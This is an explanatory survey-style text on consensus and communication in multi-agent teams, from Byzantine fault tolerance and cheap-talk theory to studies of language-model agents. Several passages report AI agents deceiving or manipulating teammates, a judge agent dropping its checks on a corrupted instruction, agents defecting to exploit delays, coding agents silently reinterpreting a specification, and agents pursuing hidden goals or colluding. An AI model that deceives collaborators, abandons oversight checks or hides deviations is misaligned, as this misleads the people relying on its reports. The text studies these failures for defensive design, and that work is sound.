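Suppose robots A, B and C start in a line at 0, 3 and 9, and only neighbours can talk to each other. B has two neighbours, so the step must be below 1/2, and the robots use 1/3. In the first round A moves to 0 + (3 − 0)/3 = 1, B moves to 3 + (0 − 3)/3 + (9 − 3)/3 = 4, and C moves to 9 + (3 − 9)/3 = 7. The table compares this team with one in which C ignores the rule and always reports 9.

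| Round | All three follow the rule (A, B, C) | C stays at 9 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 9 | 0, 3, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 4, 9 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4.7, 9 |
| 20 | 4, 4, 4 | 8.4, 8.6, 9 |

When C is stubborn and stays at 9, A and B end up there too. A stops moving only when its value equals B's, and B stops only when it is midway between A and C, so both can stop only at 9. If C had reported 900, they would have gone to 900. C need not be hostile, since a stuck sensor has the same effect. Olfati-Saber and colleagues call such an agent a leader, and a designer may want one to steer the whole team through a single robot. Two stubborn agents with different values make agreement impossible. If A stays at 0 and C at 9, B settles at 4.5.

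### Discarding extreme values

The usual defence is for each agent to ignore the most extreme values it receives. In the weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, the designer chooses F, the largest number of faulty neighbours that any agent should tolerate. In each round, an agent drops the F highest of the values above its own and the F lowest of those below it. If there are fewer than F on one side, it drops them all. It then averages the rest with its own value. Agents don't need to know which neighbours are faulty or what the rest of the network looks like, as *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) points out.

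Suppose five agents can all talk to one another. Four are honest and start at 0, 3, 5 and 8, while the fifth always reports 100. With plain averaging, the honest agents would all be at 23.2 after one round. With F = 1, each honest agent drops the 100, and those at 3, 5 and 8 also drop the 0. After one round the honest values are 4, 5.33, 5.33 and 5.33, and then all settle at 5.33.

*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) relies on the guarantee that, on a suitable network, the honest agents always end up within the range of their own starting values, whatever the faulty agents send. They may still miss the right value within that range. The honest average in the example is 4, and the agents miss it because three of them drop an honest value along with the false one. A faulty agent can also have some influence by staying inside the range. If it had always reported 8,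 the others would have settled at about 5.56.

Trimming needs a denser network than averaging does. If the three robots in the line used it with F = 1, A would drop the only value it receives, B would drop both of its neighbours' values, and C would drop B's. They would stay at 0, 3 and 9 forever, although all are honest. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes the same problem for robot teams with too few links.

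Having many links does not guarantee agreement either. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent can communicate with the rest of its group and with one partner in the other group. Splitting this network would require removing at least four agents. But if one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, each agent receives only one value from outside its group and discards it as extreme, so the groups never agree.

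*Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) defines a network as r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states the theorem that W-MSR succeeds if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F faulty neighbours. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) adds that 2F-robustness is not always enough. A 3-robust network can therefore always cope with one faulty neighbour per honest agent, but some less robust networks can too. For example, a network of four agents that can all talk to one another is only 2-robust, but trimming with F = 1 still brings the three honest agents to agreement when the fourth is faulty.

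### The Byzantine generals

Trimming suits numbers that agents can adjust gradually, but sometimes a team has to choose between distinct options. A faulty agent that may send anything, including different messages to different teammates, is called Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants. Some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The loyal ones need a procedure that guarantees two things:

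- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The earlier puzzle of two generals had reliable generals and an unreliable messenger. Here, every message arrives unaltered, its receiver knows who sent it, and anyone can detect a missing message.

If one of three generals is a traitor, they cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that loyal lieutenants take the same action. Suppose a loyal commander tells both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "He said retreat." Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports, "He said retreat." Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack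 again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order he received, so he retreats while Lieutenant 1 attacks, even though both are loyal.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, and refer them to the rigorous proof in their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). Before that paper, engineers generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

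In larger groups, the loyal generals can cope with f traitors only if there are at least 3f + 1 generals in all. For example, if a procedure allowed six generals to cope with two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would play only two traitors, so the procedure would still work, and three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

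With four generals, the lieutenants can overcome one traitor by telling one another what the commander said and following the majority. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and one false report from the traitor. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they all do the same thing, though they may not know what he wanted.

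With more traitors, lieutenants must also pass on what others told them they had heard, and the number of messages grows quickly.

| Traitors | Generals needed | Rounds of messages | Messages for one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement still requires 3f + 1 generals, even if the loyal ones only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. Anand and Pappas (2026) note in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that if some pairs of agents cannot talk directly, the network must also stay connected after the loss of any 2f agents.

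### What signatures change

Traitors have an advantage because nobody can check their reports of what others said. Suppose each general signs his orders, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, and everyone can recognise it. Lieutenant 2 can then no longer invent an order to retreat, because it would need the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see that he is a traitor, and apply a rule they agreed in advance, such as "if in doubt, retreat".

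Three generals can now handle one traitor, and a longer version of the procedure handles any number, as long as the loyal generals can reach one another without going through traitors. If the agents instead vote on a result, the honest ones must still outnumber the faulty ones, so tolerating f faulty agents takes 2f + 1 agents in total. Lamport gives the same figure in a note on the earlier paper.

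A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. A broken radar will sign its false readings too. Lamport and colleagues make a similar point about their procedures in general, which ensure that all the working processors use the same reading but not that the reading is correct. A team that needs correct readings therefore also needs several radars.

### Deciding when delays have no limit

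The generals can detect a missing message, but agents on a real network have to rely on a timeout, which cannot distinguish a dead agent from a slow one. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson considered agents that must all choose the same value, 0 or 1. No agent lies and every message eventually arrives, but a message may take any length of time, and at most one agent may stop working without warning. They proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the working agents will ever decide.

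The proof has two parts:

1. In some starting situation the result is still open, meaning that it depends on the order in which messages arrive. Consider a series of starting situations in which the agents at first all prefer 0 and then switch to 1 one at a time. If the result were always settled at the start, it would flip from 0 to 1 when some agent switched. But if that agent had stopped working before sending anything, the others could not tell the two situations apart and would have to decide the same way in both.
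2. An open situation can always stay open. If one message to one agent were about to settle the result, the others would have to be able to decide without hearing from that agent, since it might have stopped. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson show that there is then always some order of delivery in which that message arrives and the result is still open.

An unlucky series of delays can therefore keep the team undecided for ever, even if no agent actually fails.

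Practical systems may sometimes have to wait, but they are designed never to reach two conflicting decisions. Suppose 3f + 1 agents vote, at most f of them are faulty, and a decision needs 2f + 1 votes. The faulty agents cannot block a decision by staying silent. Any two sets of 2f + 1 voters have at least f + 1 members in common, so they share at least one honest agent, which will not vote for both of two conflicting decisions. The agents use timeouts only to decide when to give up on a coordinator and try another. Slow messages or a timeout that is too short can therefore delay a decision but cannot produce a conflicting one. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov built a practical system that works this way in 1999. Systems that protect only against crashes, such as Paxos and Raft, need just 2f + 1 agents.

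The theorem applies only to fixed rules, so agents can also avoid its limits by choosing at random, as Michael Ben-Or proposed in 1983. Undecided agents that do this will eventually choose the same value by chance, and the probability that they remain undecided for ever is zero.

### Corrupted messages and learned policies

Agents that learn to communicate from reward usually train with partners that send honest messages, so they have no reason to learn caution. The way they combine messages can also give a faulty sender a lot of influence. A team that averages its messages, as CommNet does, has the same weakness as the line of robots. In TarMAC, the sender writes the signature that determines how much attention its message gets, so a faulty agent can draw attention away from the others. Jan Blumenkamp and Amanda Prorok showed in 2020 that a single self-interested agent can learn to manipulate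 a cooperative team through a shared learned channel and greatly outperform the team.

Learned messages are lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so it is not obvious how to trim them. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) proposes combining actions instead. Each agent learns to act on its own observation and a small random sample of the messages it receives. When it has to act, it draws many such samples, works out an action from each, and takes the most common one. If actions are numbers, such as a steering angle, it takes the median.

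The defence assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the messages an agent receives, but can change those in any way. Suppose an agent receives six messages and one is false. Of the 15 possible pairs of messages, 5 contain the false one. If an action gets votes from more than 5 pairs, at least one of those pairs contains only true messages, so the false message cannot have produced that action by itself. This holds whatever the false message contains, so the defence counts as certified rather than merely tested.

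If two of six messages are false and the agent samples them in pairs, only 6 of the 15 possible pairs contain no false message, so false messages could change the result of the vote. If the agent samples one message at a time, 4 of the 6 samples are honest and keep the majority, but the agent can no longer combine what two teammates tell it.

Voting also works badly when only one teammate knows something important. Its message appears in 5 of the 15 pairs, so the other 10 can outvote it. In the four-room building, the searcher who sees the casualty is its partner's only source of information, so no voting scheme can protect the partner. All the methods so far need several sources of the same information, whether radars, neighbours or teammates.

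### Language-model agents that try to agree

Language-model agents can fail to agree even without an attacker. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer any number over another. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave their reasons to everyone, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents finished with the same number and one of them had started with it.

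With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded more often (46.6%) than groups of 16 (33.3%). Telling agents that some of them might be malicious, when none were, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and made it take about twice as long to finish.

The task is easy, since all the agents would agree after one round if each adopted the lowest number proposed. But they had no such convention and had to choose by discussion among their own starting numbers, which were all equally good.

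Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. Even one made the success rate collapse. The malicious agents were weaker than Byzantine ones because they had to send the same message to everyone. They rarely got the honest agents to stop on a bad result. Most runs failed because the agents ran out of time, much as a voting system can stall without ever reaching contradictory decisions. The stopping rule probably contributed, because when four malicious agents refuse to stop, all eight honest ones have to vote to stop in the same round. The study tested only one malicious strategy and two fairly small models, so its percentages are weak evidence about stronger models.

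Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using the small model Llama-3.2-3B. By the 3f + 1 rule, a group with 15 honest members can tolerate up to seven Byzantine ones, but these agents often failed with far fewer. As a remedy, the researchers tried trimming, using a program that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent read them. In one test it always removed six from each end, more than the number of malicious agents.

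| Malicious agents | Agreement without trimming | Agreement with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the gap is wide. Trimming helped even when every agent was honest, so part of the gain came from showing the agents a narrower range of numbers. The test also favoured trimming because the malicious agents were told to push towards the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed inside the honest range could evade it. It is also unclear how to extend the method beyond numbers, such as proposals from 0 to 50, because a false sentence in a plan has no highest or lowest value to remove.

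*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reaches the more favourable conclusion that teams of language-model agents are more reliable than teams of traditional agents when some members are Byzantine. The tasks may explain the difference, because that work used problems such as mathematical reasoning, where an agent can check a teammate's claim for itself, whereas agents who are free to choose any number between 0 and 50 have nothing to check.

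### A liar in the Stag Hunt

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested what agents do after a teammate has deceived them. Four language models played five rounds of the Stag Hunt. In each round, every player broadcast one word and then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four chose the stag, each earned 10 points. Otherwise, those who chose the hare earned 3 and those who chose the stag earned nothing. El Mir and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its own score, so the players were not a team with a shared reward.

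Without a liar, all four players hunted the stag together in 77% of rounds. The researchers then replaced one player with a program that always said "stag" and always hunted the hare. Full cooperation fell to 0%, but this was inevitable because one player never hunted the stag. The other three players' choices are more informative about the models. They chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% after the first betrayal and 38% by the last round.

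Hunting the stag has the higher expected score only if the chance that everyone else will do so is above 30%, since 10 × 0.3 = 3. After several identical betrayals, that chance was close to zero, so many players were losing points by continuing to hunt it. The models differed consistently in how they responded to betrayal. In the first set of games, Mixtral and DeepSeek never hunted the stag again after being deceived. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying, and earned 0.45 points a round compared with 2.42 for the other two. In one game, Qwen's written reasoning mentioned the earlier failures but treated the repeated friendly messages as a sign of growing trust.

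When the liar hunted the hare only half the time, it earned 2.64 points a round against 2.37 for the others. It also kept some of their trust, and they still chose the stag 48% of the time in the last round.

The same study found that honest players cooperated much less when they knew that they could not see everyone's messages.

| What players could see | Full cooperation, players informed of the limits | Full cooperation, players not informed |
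|---|---|---|
| All messages | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' messages | 5% | 100% |
| One central player's messages | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the players' reasoning about hidden information caused the damage, rather than the missing information. This is plausible, but the two versions differed in other ways. The informed players' instructions prompted them to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The uninformed players' instructions did not include the number of players. In the first row of the table, players in both versions saw every message, so the difference between them shows that wording alone had an effect.

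### Faults in working systems

Agreement games isolate one difficulty, whereas Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, put faults into complete systems. They used 15 types of fault and three systems: MetaGPT, which writes programs; CAMEL, which here shopped on a simulated website; and Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has one agent judge another's reasoning. Each system ran with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. Its score was the share of its normally solvable tasks that it still solved with the fault.

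To test faults in delivery alone, the researchers duplicated messages, sent them back to their senders or delivered them to the wrong agents. MetaGPT, the only system in which they could test this, kept more than 93% of its successes because its software removes duplicates and delivers to each agent only the messages meant for its role. Other delivery faults did much more harm in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where 80.2% of the faults introduced, such as lost or incomplete messages, ended in failure. About a fifth of those failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

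False content was harder for MetaGPT to handle. When Jia and colleagues replaced facts in an agent's output with plausible errors, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. Its agents work in sequence, so later ones build on what they receive. When the researchers put impossible steps into plans, MetaGPT kept as little as 44% of its successes, while Table-Critic kept more than 89% because its judge sent bad work back for correction. The two systems did different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the judge.

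The researchers also tested a fault that disables the judge. They instructed it to trust the other agent's output without checking, then put errors into that output. With DeepSeek-V3, Table-Critic still kept 70.6% of its successes. With GPT-5, the stronger model, it kept 6.3%. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction and usually accepted the faulty reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and questioned the errors. In MetaGPT and CAMEL, the same kind of fault reduced the score to zero. Table-Critic's check depended on the judge's instructions, whereas MetaGPT's filter for duplicate messages was part of the program, so a corrupted instruction could not switch it off. The filter caught every duplicate.

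## Whether the goal is really shared

An agent that works exactly as its designer intended can still mislead its teammates if its goal differs slightly from theirs. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the team shares a goal, but they mean different things by "shared goal".

### Three meanings of a shared goal

The strictest meaning of a shared goal is a shared reward, as in a Dec-POMDP. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem that full disclosure is best when messages are free depends on this assumption.

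Developers of language-model teams usually rely on a common instruction instead, which guarantees only that the agents receive the same words. The agents may interpret those words differently, and even if they don't, the words may not describe a common goal, which requires identical preferences over outcomes. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two agents who want the same prize have symmetric goals, but are rivals if only one can win it. For example, telling every agent to "maximise your own score" can set them against each other.

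Theories of teamwork assume that the agents believe they share a goal. In a convoy, for example, this belief lets each driver carry on when no report comes. But the belief may be false, and agents often have little to base it on except one another's messages. How far they can trust those messages depends on how close their real goals are.

### How talk degrades as interests part

Suppose a visiting robot from another company needs time at the warehouse's charger. Only the robot knows how empty its battery is, and therefore what share of the next hour would be best for the warehouse. That share is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The robot wants slightly more, θ + b. It sends a request, and the dispatcher grants a share a. The dispatcher loses (a − θ)² and the robot loses (a − θ − b)², so both dislike a large error in either direction. The dispatcher knows b, and sending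 a request adds nothing to the robot's loss. This is the standard example of the Crawford–Sobel model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

Let b be 0.05, or three minutes. If the dispatcher granted whatever the robot asked for, the robot would ask for three minutes too many. If the dispatcher then subtracted three minutes, the robot would add six, and so on. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* why vaguer messages can still work. If the robot has only a few possible messages, the next one up may be too large an exaggeration to be tempting.

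An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for each side, that neither side gains by abandoning alone. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals θ lies in. With b = 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three messages. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

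| Message | True need θ | In minutes | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 0.133 | 0 to 8 | 0.067 (4 minutes) |
| "Some" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 8 to 28 | 0.300 (18 minutes) |
| "A lot" | 0.467 to 1 | 28 to 60 | 0.733 (44 minutes) |

The cut points follow from what each side wants:

1. The dispatcher's best response to a message is the middle of its interval.
2. A robot whose need is exactly at a cut point must be indifferent between the messages on either side. Its ideal share is therefore halfway between the two shares on offer. For example, a robot that needs 8 minutes wants 11, which is 7 minutes from both 4 and 18.
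3. This is possible only if each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, which here means 0.2, or 12 minutes.
4. If the shortest of three intervals has length x, then x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x = 0.133. With four intervals, 4x + 1.2 would have to equal 1, which would make x negative.

For N messages, the cut points are kᵢ = i/N + 2bi(i − N), a formula that *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) takes from the original paper. The largest possible N satisfies 1/(2N(N + 1)) ≤ b < 1/(2N(N − 1)), according to *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025). The next table applies both formulas. The typical error is the square root of the dispatcher's average loss.

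| Bias b | Most messages | Dispatcher's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 (0.6 minutes) | 7 | 3.4 minutes |
| 0.05 (3 minutes) | 3 | 7.6 minutes |
| 0.10 (6 minutes) | 2 | 10.5 minutes |
| 0.20 (12 minutes) | 2 | 14.8 minutes |
| 0.25 (15 minutes) or more | 1 | 17.3 minutes |

If there is only one possible message, the dispatcher learns nothing from the request. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes that full information passes only if the bias b is exactly 0, and even a small bias causes disproportionately large errors. When the two sides disagree by 0.6 minutes, the dispatcher's typical error is more than five times that.

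The robot is also worse off when it cannot commit to reporting its true need. With b = 0.05, the share it gets typically misses its own ideal by 8.1 minutes, but with that commitment it would always miss by three minutes. A battery gauge that the dispatcher could read would therefore help them both.

The model has only one sender and one request. *Who Says What* (2026) considers several players who each hold part of the information and also want their actions to match. Their reports can be at least as detailed as in the original model. Every version of such a game also has a worse equilibrium, which Farrell and Rabin call babbling, in which the sender's messages are random and the receiver ignores them. Babbling exists even when b is 0, which is why the two untrained searchers could not start using their signal. But Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd between partners who share a language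 and have no reason to lie.

### A promise the speaker would make anyway

Talk can fail even when everyone prefers the same outcome. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a Stag Hunt between Artemis and Calliope.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9 each | Artemis 0, Calliope 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | Artemis 8, Calliope 0 | 7 each |

Both do best if both hunt the stag, so Artemis might say, "I'll hunt stag." If she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to keep her word. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. But Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that Artemis would say the same thing if she meant to hunt rabbits, since she then gets 8 if Calliope hunts the stag and only 7 if Calliope competes for rabbits. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and this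 one is not. Calliope should hunt the stag only if she is more than 7/8 sure that Artemis will too. According to Lo's *Language and Coordination Games* (2007), Joseph Farrell thought that listeners should believe a self-committing message, while Aumann thought that it had to be self-signalling as well.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played for money and changed partners between rounds. One player in each pair could send the other a note with their intended action.

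| Game and note | Both chose the action that is best for the pair |
|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no note | 16% |
| Stag Hunt, sender wrote the note and then chose | 86% |
| Stag Hunt, sender chose and then wrote the note | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, sender wrote the note and then chose | 2% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only about one in ten of them did. So the students did not feel bound by a written promise, and its credibility in the Stag Hunt came from the payoffs. Aumann's argument does not describe how people usually behave, but it fits their behavior better when the sender chooses an action before writing the note. Charness found no obvious theoretical reason for this order to matter. Notes written after the choice worked for some groups and not for others, and under the strictest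 statistical test their results did not differ significantly from those with no notes.

A shared reward would remove Aumann's objection. Suppose the hunters pool what they catch, so that the team scores 18 if both hunt the stag, 14 if both hunt rabbits and 8 if they split up. If Artemis means to hunt rabbits, she now wants Calliope to hunt rabbits too, so she has no reason to promise otherwise. Calliope also needs to be only 3/8 sure of her. Agents with a shared reward rank every outcome alike, whereas the original hunters agree only on the best one. (The constant liar in El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt gained nothing by lying, because a hare paid the same whatever the others did.)

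### Credit for joint work

Engineers often give agents individual rewards because a shared reward is hard to learn from. Suppose robot A shares a loading dock with robots B and C, which would deliver ten pallets a day without A.

| What A does | A's pallets | B and C's pallets | Team total | Total minus what B and C would deliver without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the dock | 5 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
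| Gives way | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Gives way on a day when B and C can deliver only 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

If A's reward is the number of pallets it delivers itself, it learns to block the dock. If its reward is the team total, giving way is better, but A may be slow to learn this. It might give way on the bad day and score 9, then block the dock on a normal day and score 11, and learn that blocking is better. Hammond and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. When several agents learn at once, it can be unclear whose actions caused a good or bad result.

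The last column shows a remedy called the difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000. It subtracts what the team would have achieved without A from what the team did achieve. A cannot affect the subtracted number, so it can raise its own reward only by raising the team's. The subtraction also removes the effect of the bad day. The drawback is having to estimate what would have happened without A, which usually takes a simulator or a learned model.

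The reward also affects what A will tell the others. Suppose A sees that the dock is free, and B could deliver an extra pallet if it knew. If A's reward counts only its own pallets, A gains nothing by telling B and may lose its own place at the dock. With a team or difference reward, B's extra pallet counts for A too. Individual rewards helped IC3Net's simulated cars learn from their own mistakes, but agents with such rewards may have no reason to share what they know.

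### One instruction, several readings

Language-model agents may work towards different things even when their interests don't conflict. *Towards a Responsible LLM-empowered Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a warning to "slow down due to road conditions", which vehicles might carry out in different ways.

Acharya (2026), in *Semantic Consensus*, calls this semantic intent divergence. Agents reason from their own separate contexts and arrive at inconsistent interpretations of a shared objective. Their combined actions then contradict each other, break a policy or produce a state that the business process does not allow. For example, a support agent closes a complaint with a refund while a compliance agent puts the same customer's transactions on hold. Each is right in its own context, and no format check finds an error because they use different tools on different records.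 Acharya distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- contradictory intent, as when one agent approves a loan and another rejects it;
- resource contention, as when two agents allocate 50 and 40 units from a stock of 60;
- causal violation, as when one agent cancels an order that another is shipping.

Acharya's remedy is a program that requires agents to register their intentions before acting. If two intentions conflict, the program applies company policy, then the agents' relative authority, then the order of registration, and refers anything still unresolved to a person. In 600 test runs, every workflow finished with this program, compared with 25.1% when a judge checked the results afterwards and 0.2% with no check.

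The evidence about real teams is weak because the runs simulated coordination patterns without live language models. The figures are also hard to reconcile, since the program detected only 65.2% of the conflicts, yet Acharya counts every workflow as free of unresolved conflicts. About 72% of the program's alarms were false, and giving the agents a shared business vocabulary did not reduce that percentage.

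*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) describes how two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, separately built the same analysis of simulated data. The instructions specified signals with a signal-to-noise ratio "in [7,50]". Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8, the threshold for detecting a signal. Codex used 7 and recorded one missed detection at 7.97. Neither mentioned the ambiguity. If they had been teammates, each handling half the data, they would have merged results from different ranges.

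Using copies of one model does not solve the problem. According to *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), ambiguous requirements increase variation between repeated answers from the same model as well as between models. Copies can also agree on the wrong interpretation. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested three coding models on tasks with details removed and found cases where a model made the same mistake each time. Agents that shared such a mistake would not detect it by comparing answers.

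Agents also often fail to report a conflict that they can recognise. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas with equal authority. When asked directly whether the two were compatible, the models said no in 33% of answers and mentioned some tension in another 63%. While doing an ordinary task, they stated the incompatibility in 7% of answers and mentioned no tension in 50%. A designer can therefore learn more by asking each agent what conflicts it sees than by waiting for it to raise them.

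### Agents that answer to different people

*MPAC* (2026) calls a session single-principal if every agent is accountable to the same principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. In a multi-principal session, the agents act for independent principals, none of whom has authority over the others' agents. No single principal can settle a dispute, so they need an agreement, an arbitration rule or an arbiter. Agents can't assume that the others are well-intentioned or follow the same policies. Each principal must also be able to verify afterwards who decided what, and Singh argues for public commitments for the same reason.

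*CalBench* (2026) tests this kind of session with assistants that each manage a private calendar and must agree on a schedule. An assistant that cares only about its own user is like the visiting robot. It benefits from overstating how inconvenient a time slot is, so the others have reason to discount what it says. The benchmark measures whether the schedule works, how the burden is spread among users, and how much private information leaks.

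Language models may also be poorly prepared for this role. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that developers typically train models for one user, and that the models do not reliably separate information from different parties. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested agents that act for one person while talking to someone whose interests may differ. Some models refused the other side's manipulative requests while still following their principal's legitimate ones. Others refused broadly, which protects the principal but makes the agent less useful.

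*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) extends the worry to teams with one owner. In these teams, a supervisor agent delegates to agents that have information it lacks and may have goals of their own. The paper cites evidence that language-model agents sometimes pursue hidden goals and deceive people or other agents. This evidence shows that agents with the same owner need not share a goal, but it does not measure how often goals differ in ordinary teams.

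### Delay as a temptation

Late messages leave a cooperative team with outdated information. When agents have separate rewards, delay can also give them a reason to exploit one another. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested this with two language-model agents playing a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds.

Every second, the agents chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other less than 1. A change of action took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The researchers told the agents about the delay and told each to maximise its own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay. They ran ten trials for each delay with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4, and measured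 behaviour in the last 20 seconds.

With both models, mutual cooperation was highest without delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Exploitation, in which one agent defected and the other cooperated, rose and then fell. Mutual defection stayed about the same.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to slower retaliation, which lets a defector earn 5 for longer. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign of patience and chose to defect. Longer delays make defecting even more tempting, but they also slow revenge and counter-revenge, so fewer rounds of them occur. The researchers reproduced both curves with a simple model in which an agent usually copies the other's last action and otherwise defects with a probability that grows with the delay.

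Cooperation may have recovered at long delays partly because the trials lasted only 60 seconds. With a delay of 20 seconds, a defection and the response to it take up 40 of those seconds. The agents also received only the last 15 seconds of history, and all had the same assigned personality. The fall in cooperation at moderate delays is more likely to carry over to other settings, since earlier experiments with people also found less cooperation when reactions were slower.

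These agents had the same instruction but different goals. If the pair had shared one reward, cooperating would have earned them 6 and any other combination less, so the delay would not have tempted either agent to defect.

Messages can help agents with separate rewards resume cooperation. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two repeated games between language-model agents. In the game without messages, one agent defected in round 6 to test the other. The two then retaliated and forgave at different times, and settled into mutual defection from about round 20 until the game ended at round 30. In the game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17, told each other that they hoped to cooperate, and mostly did so from then on. These are single games chosen as illustrations, but they show how two agents can get stuck in mutual defection when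 neither can propose a return to cooperation.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What people want | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | The agents' actions do not fit together |
| Conflict | Different, but overlapping | Cooperation | The agents miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none |
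| Collusion | Compatible with one another | Competition or independent checks | The agents cooperate at other people's expense |

To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers deliberately chose opposing rules, the experiment shows that agents with the same goal can fail in this way, but not how often they do. A message such as "I'm pulling left" would probably have prevented the failures, because neither driver had a reason to lie.

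A message may not resolve a conflict, since each side may doubt what the other says. Hammond and colleagues argue that even agents that serve their own principals faithfully can together produce disastrous results when those principals' interests differ. In one benchmark they describe, groups of language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishing lake, and the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

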